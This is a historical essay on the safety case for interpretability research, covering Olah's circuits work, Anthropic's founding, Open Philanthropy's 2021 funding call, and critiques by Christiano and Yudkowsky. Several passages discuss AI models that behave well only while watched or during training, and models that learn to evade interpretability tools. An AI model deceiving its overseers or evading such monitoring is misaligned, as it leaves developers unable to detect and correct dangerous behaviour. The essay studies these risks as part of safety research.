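One argument for interpretability was that inner alignment seemed to require it, since developers who search for inputs that make a model misbehave can't be sure of finding every one. They can try to prove a model safe on all possible inputs, but very capable systems may have too many kinds of input to describe. The author admitted that they hadn't proved interpretability was necessary and just couldn't think of another way. As a check, they went through Hubinger's 11 proposals for safe advanced AI and found that each seemed to need either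 good interpretability or myopia.

The author also thought that perfect transparency might be enough to control AI, at least in theory. If developers could read everything a model knew from its weights, they would notice if a model built to run a paperclip factory was learning about biological weapons, and could discard it. A commenter objected that a competent model might come up with a catastrophic plan only after deployment. The author replied that a model whose weights no longer change can plan only with what it has already learned. But the commenter thought it could still build a dangerous plan out of pieces that looked harmless separately. This seems right, and it is another form of the Game of Life problem, since someone could have a complete list of what a model knows and still not know what it will do.

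The other reasons were less direct. Understanding current models might help people forecast when AGI would arrive, and people who joined a growing field early would gain useful experience even if AI turned out to be safe by default. Rohin Shah agreed with the two safety arguments but thought there were better ways to improve forecasts.

The essay reviews the circuits work favourably but lists some problems with it. Collecting example images for every neuron takes much more work as networks and datasets grow. The method also relies on networks having fairly separate parts, and people's labels for neurons are subjective. The essay suggests experiments that could test how separate the parts are. InceptionV1 has a neuron that seems to detect black-and-white images by checking for the absence of colour. Researchers could delete the colour detectors that feed this neuron and measure how much worse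 it performs. They could also delete the neuron itself and see whether the network can still learn to tell black-and-white photographs from colour ones. If it can, some of the ability must be stored elsewhere.

The commenter wondered whom the essay was meant to persuade, since many safety researchers already thought transparency was useful. These researchers worked on other things partly because they had different skills and partly because they didn't know what to look for inside a model. The commenter named Paul Christiano as someone who knew the subject fairly well but was less interested in it.

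### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the founders decided to make interpretability a central part of the company's direction and apply it to language models. In 2021 they developed some of the mathematics and software this required. They soon found neurons they could understand, as in vision models, but most neurons were polysemantic.

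Anthropic therefore inherited both the circuits method and its main unsolved problem. It could also give interpretability researchers access to large models that their own colleagues were building, which a university grant could not easily provide.

Amodei took part in these events. His essay advertises jobs on the interpretability team at his company, Anthropic, and describes plans to use the research for commercial advantage. His account is good evidence of what the founders intended, but he has an obvious reason to present the early vision work as the beginning of a success.

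### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on aligning AI systems built from large neural networks. Interpretability was one of four research directions, along with measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI truthful. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, offered each project up to $1 million over a period of up to two years. Anyone could apply, and proposals were due on 10 January 2022.

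Olah wrote the interpretability section, but Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted it under their own names, as *Interpretability*, so that he would not feel obliged to answer comments.

He began by dividing safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for a problem they expect and use human feedback to correct it. They have no such plan for problems they never thought to test for, including a model that behaves well only until training ends. Software engineers face a similar difficulty, but they can read the code. Reverse compilation would let developers do the same for neural networks.

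He cited the circuits articles as evidence that people can recover readable algorithms from weights, at least on a small scale. He used CLIP to show that this might reveal unexpected problems. For example, a neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely, and one for LGBT identity did the same for "I feel accepted". These examples made a stronger case for auditing than the curve detectors did, because curve detection hadn't worried anyone.

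Applicants had to propose methods that connected a network's parameters to algorithms people could understand. The methods had to work on widely used types of network and be able to discover unexpected algorithms. Olah preferred a rigorous understanding of a small part of a model to a looser understanding of the whole. A method could require a lot of human work, as long as that work did not grow exponentially with model size. He was open to other approaches but expected most proposals to resemble the circuits work.

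The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely, and Olah suggested several ways to define this. One resembles a mathematical proof by induction. Let D_l be the claim that researchers have correctly described every neuron in layer l. They already know what the pixels are, so D_0 is true. If they can then show that

D_(l−1) ⇒ D_l for every layer l,

they have correctly described the whole network. Olah noted that people could use the same process to verify some kinds of safety claim.

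The proof is straightforward only if the descriptions are exact, though. Suppose that each layer's description captures 95 per cent of what matters, and that these fractions multiply from layer to layer. Over 20 layers, the descriptions would together capture only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Errors needn't accumulate this badly, but researchers would have to show that they don't.

Another definition requires researchers to explain every weight, as they could already do for the weights connecting wheel detectors to car detectors. A third requires them to write the weights themselves without consulting the originals. Olah thought his team had roughly met all three standards for the curve circuit, but nobody had met them for a whole network.

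In April 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $14,459,002 across all four directions, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. It later raised the total to $15,700,072. The later list has 23 recipients, five of them under interpretability, including David Bau of Northeastern University and Ruth Fong of Princeton. If those five received average shares, interpretability got about $3.4 million, though the real figure could be quite different. Bau later received another $562,128 over two years to study large language models.

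Funders have continued to support this research, and some now seek work on deception specifically. In its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

### Christiano's test of understanding

Christiano responded to the call on 5 November 2021 in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (Christiano, 2021). He warned that he was no expert and that these were off-the-cuff thoughts, but said he was much more interested in this kind of interpretability, and more optimistic about it, than he had been four years earlier. He gave Olah a lot of credit for championing it in the meantime.

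Christiano's simplest argument was that interpretability could provide a warning. If people had a reasonably complete account of how a model was thinking, they could tell if it was behaving well only because they were watching. The warning might not be enough to fix the problem, but it would be a start. Christiano shared the worry that training a model against an interpretability tool teaches it to evade the tool, but developers who used their tools only for warning would put much less pressure on the model to do so.

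The result that excited him most was a preliminary experiment in *Curve Circuits*. When the team set the outputs of the curve neurons to zero, the network's accuracy fell by 3.3 per cent. When they substituted Olah's hand-written neurons, the network regained about half of what it had lost:

(A_hand − A_zero) / (A_original − A_zero) ≈ ½,

where each A is the network's accuracy with that version of the neurons. This is a harder test than comparing responses to drawn curves, because the substitutes have to be useful to the rest of the network when it classifies real photographs.

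Christiano thought that replacing part of a network without making it perform worse would be much stronger evidence than anything else people had about neural networks. Recovering half the lost accuracy fell well short of that. The sample was so small that some or all of the effect could be noise, although he doubted that all of it was. Setting neurons to zero may also do unusual damage, because later layers were trained with some activity from them. A crude imitation with roughly the right statistics might then recover half the lost accuracy without detecting curves properly. He also suspected that curve detectors were among the easiest neurons to replace.

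Christiano recommended that someone new to alignment research try to "finish the job" on curve detectors. He saw obvious room for improvement because the hand-written neurons worked only in greyscale. The newcomer could make the task easier by using any efficient function of the earlier neurons, instead of keeping the network's design and choosing each weight. They could also compare their version with the original repeatedly and learn from the differences, which Olah had avoided so as not to cheat. Covering just one orientation of curve would be enough.

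He was less worried than Olah about scale. He thought the main obstacle was that researchers almost never understood any part of a network well, so they should learn to do that first. He saw a very good chance that people could eventually automate the steps efficiently enough to use them on the largest models. But he warned against moving to larger models too soon, because the easiest parts might become even easier to understand while the hardest parts became harder, and researchers should in some sense be aiming at the hardest.

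### Recruiting researchers

The safety argument for interpretability also reached people who were still deciding what to work on. The announcement of the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, posted on 20 October 2021, linked to Hubinger's 2019 post about Olah's views. Neel Nanda's overview of alignment research, posted on 15 December for people who wanted to know what alignment researchers did, also linked to it. Nanda treated interpretability as likely to help under many different assumptions about the danger. It is unclear from these links how many newcomers the argument persuaded.

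Olah had hoped to change machine learning much more broadly. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he wanted deliberate design to replace trial and error as the normal way of building models. He imagined a field where many people would spend their careers cataloguing what networks contain, without needing to build new ones.

Olah compared the existing field to people who had only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood, and who might not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they had seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had done so. Similarly, he thought that researchers who got used to understanding even part of their models would find their ignorance of the rest alarming. This could make AI safer even if interpretability tools never caught a dangerous model, but it depends on researchers seeing enough successful analyses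 to change what they consider normal.

Olah gave researchers practical reasons to move into interpretability. Few laboratories could afford to train the largest models, but a person without large computers could still study an existing one. He argued that many easy discoveries remained and that the work resembled traditional science. In the 2021 call, he described the search for new features and circuits as a fairly safe first project, because researchers could reliably find something interesting.

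The argument about computers was only partly right. Years later, a commenter on the 2019 post asked whether the prediction had come true, and the answer was "Sort of?" Interpretability was more accessible than training big models, but small groups still couldn't get access to the biggest ones. Olah argued in 2021 that some safety problems appear only in the biggest models.

Academic incentives were another obstacle, because universities tended to reward papers that set new records on standard tests. Olah hoped *Distill* would reduce this problem. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated pathways and judge the evidence. He thought they could get funding and would find experiments much easier to run. Amodei made a similar appeal to neuroscientists in 2025.

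### Would it speed up AI?

Olah accepted that interpretability would probably help researchers build more powerful models sooner by improving their understanding of existing ones, but he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. He argued that if deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs, AI would advance faster. But the field would also move towards deliberate design, which he thought would help alignment a great deal. If deliberate design couldn't beat automated methods, interpretability would not speed up AI much, and people could still use it for auditing.

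A commenter on the 2019 post was wary because this sounded so neat. The commenter suggested that perhaps nobody could reach AGI by trial and error alone, but that a moderate understanding would be enough to build it but not to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence through blind search, so trial and error could probably do it too. He thought interpretability would open up additional routes to AGI that were easier to align. Even if developers took the fastest route, it would be better for that to be one of these easier-to-align routes.

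Olah added that trial and error was far ahead of deliberate design at improving models, so interpretability should produce large safety benefits before it sped up AI. His best example of interpretability improving a model was a study of checkerboard patterns in the images that networks generate. Even that study did more to help models do what their designers intended than to raise scores on a standard test.

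Another commenter divided the field into theorists, who explain how models work, and experimenters, who try things until something works better. Theorists might explain the current best models, which would be good for safety. But experimenters would then use the theorists' papers to search more efficiently and build better models that nobody understood.

This is a serious problem for Olah's argument, because he assumed that the harm and the benefit would arrive together. Anyone can use a published discovery to build a stronger model, including people with no interest in deliberate design. One commenter thought people should discount stories like this one because they depend on several steps. On this view, the direct effect of understanding a system is to make its builders more likely to get what they want. That is a sensible starting point, but it does not rule out the indirect effect.

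Olah had also asked machine-learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do this, but would then also make AI more capable. His hopes of changing machine learning were therefore hard to separate from the risk of speeding it up. That risk was still fairly small in 2021, because the vision findings had done little to help people build better networks.

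### Would it come too late?

In an online discussion in September 2021, published that November, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that Olah would achieve far too little, far too late. He expected that when developers faced an AGI they couldn't align, they would be able to use their tools to see interesting patterns inside it, but not to tell whether it was plotting to kill them. He still considered Olah exceptional for working on something that could lead somewhere important.

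Yudkowsky expected competition to make the deadline especially tight. He thought a second group would have AGI within about three months to two years of the first, perhaps by stealing the code. The first group would have only that long to align its own system and find a way to prevent a disaster. If interpretability researchers waited until such a system was built to begin the slow work of understanding it, they could not expect to finish in time.

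Christiano offered a possible reply, although he didn't address it to Yudkowsky. He suggested that researchers could learn a lot about how stronger models might behave by studying weaker ones, and could give an early warning without understanding any model completely. Whether this answers Yudkowsky depends on what people would do with the warning. Yudkowsky thought that even vastly better cooperation would not be enough, because nobody knew how to align a system powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one. But a few years' warning could be extremely valuable to someone who thinks alignment is merely difficult.

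Amodei accepted much of the worry that interpretability might not be ready in time. He wrote in 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. If the company missed that goal and his other estimates were right, powerful systems would arrive at least three years before dependable tools.

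He replied that the race was not all-or-nothing, since each advance would help developers find more problems. He also wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China, so that democratic countries could use a one- or two-year lead to make interpretability more reliable. By his own timeline, even two years might not be enough. The restrictions would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

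### How much did the vision findings matter?

The safety argument was older than the published findings, and Olah's explanation of why auditors would be useful did not depend on curve detectors. In the call he wrote for Open Philanthropy, he supported his warning about models that behave well only in training by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment by Hubinger and his co-authors.

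GPT-3 made language models a more urgent subject. Olah listed questions he especially wanted applicants to study, including whether GPT-3 represents the beliefs of people in a conversation and whether language models deliberately deceive users. Open Philanthropy funded three other research directions that didn't depend on the vision work. It would probably have funded work on aligning large neural networks even without the research on InceptionV1.

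Olah's reputation mattered too. He wrote the interpretability section, so its praise for circuits is not an independent judgement by the funder. Open Philanthropy had consulted him well before the circuits articles, when he, Christiano and Amodei were among four technical advisers on a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But his reputation came partly from earlier work on vision networks, so it is hard to separate from the research programme that produced the findings.

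Christiano's comments are the best evidence that the findings themselves changed someone's mind. He had known the arguments about deception for years, so they can't easily explain why he became more enthusiastic. In November 2021 he called the circuits articles probably the best example of the work that excited him and singled out the hand-written curve neurons. But he was describing a change over four years and did not say how much of it the articles had caused.

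The findings probably influenced which kind of interpretability got funding more than whether the field got any. Olah asked applicants for rigorous explanations of small parts of a network, based on its weights, which is almost exactly what the curve studies had provided. Without those studies, Open Philanthropy might still have supported interpretability, but it would have had much less reason to believe this approach could work.
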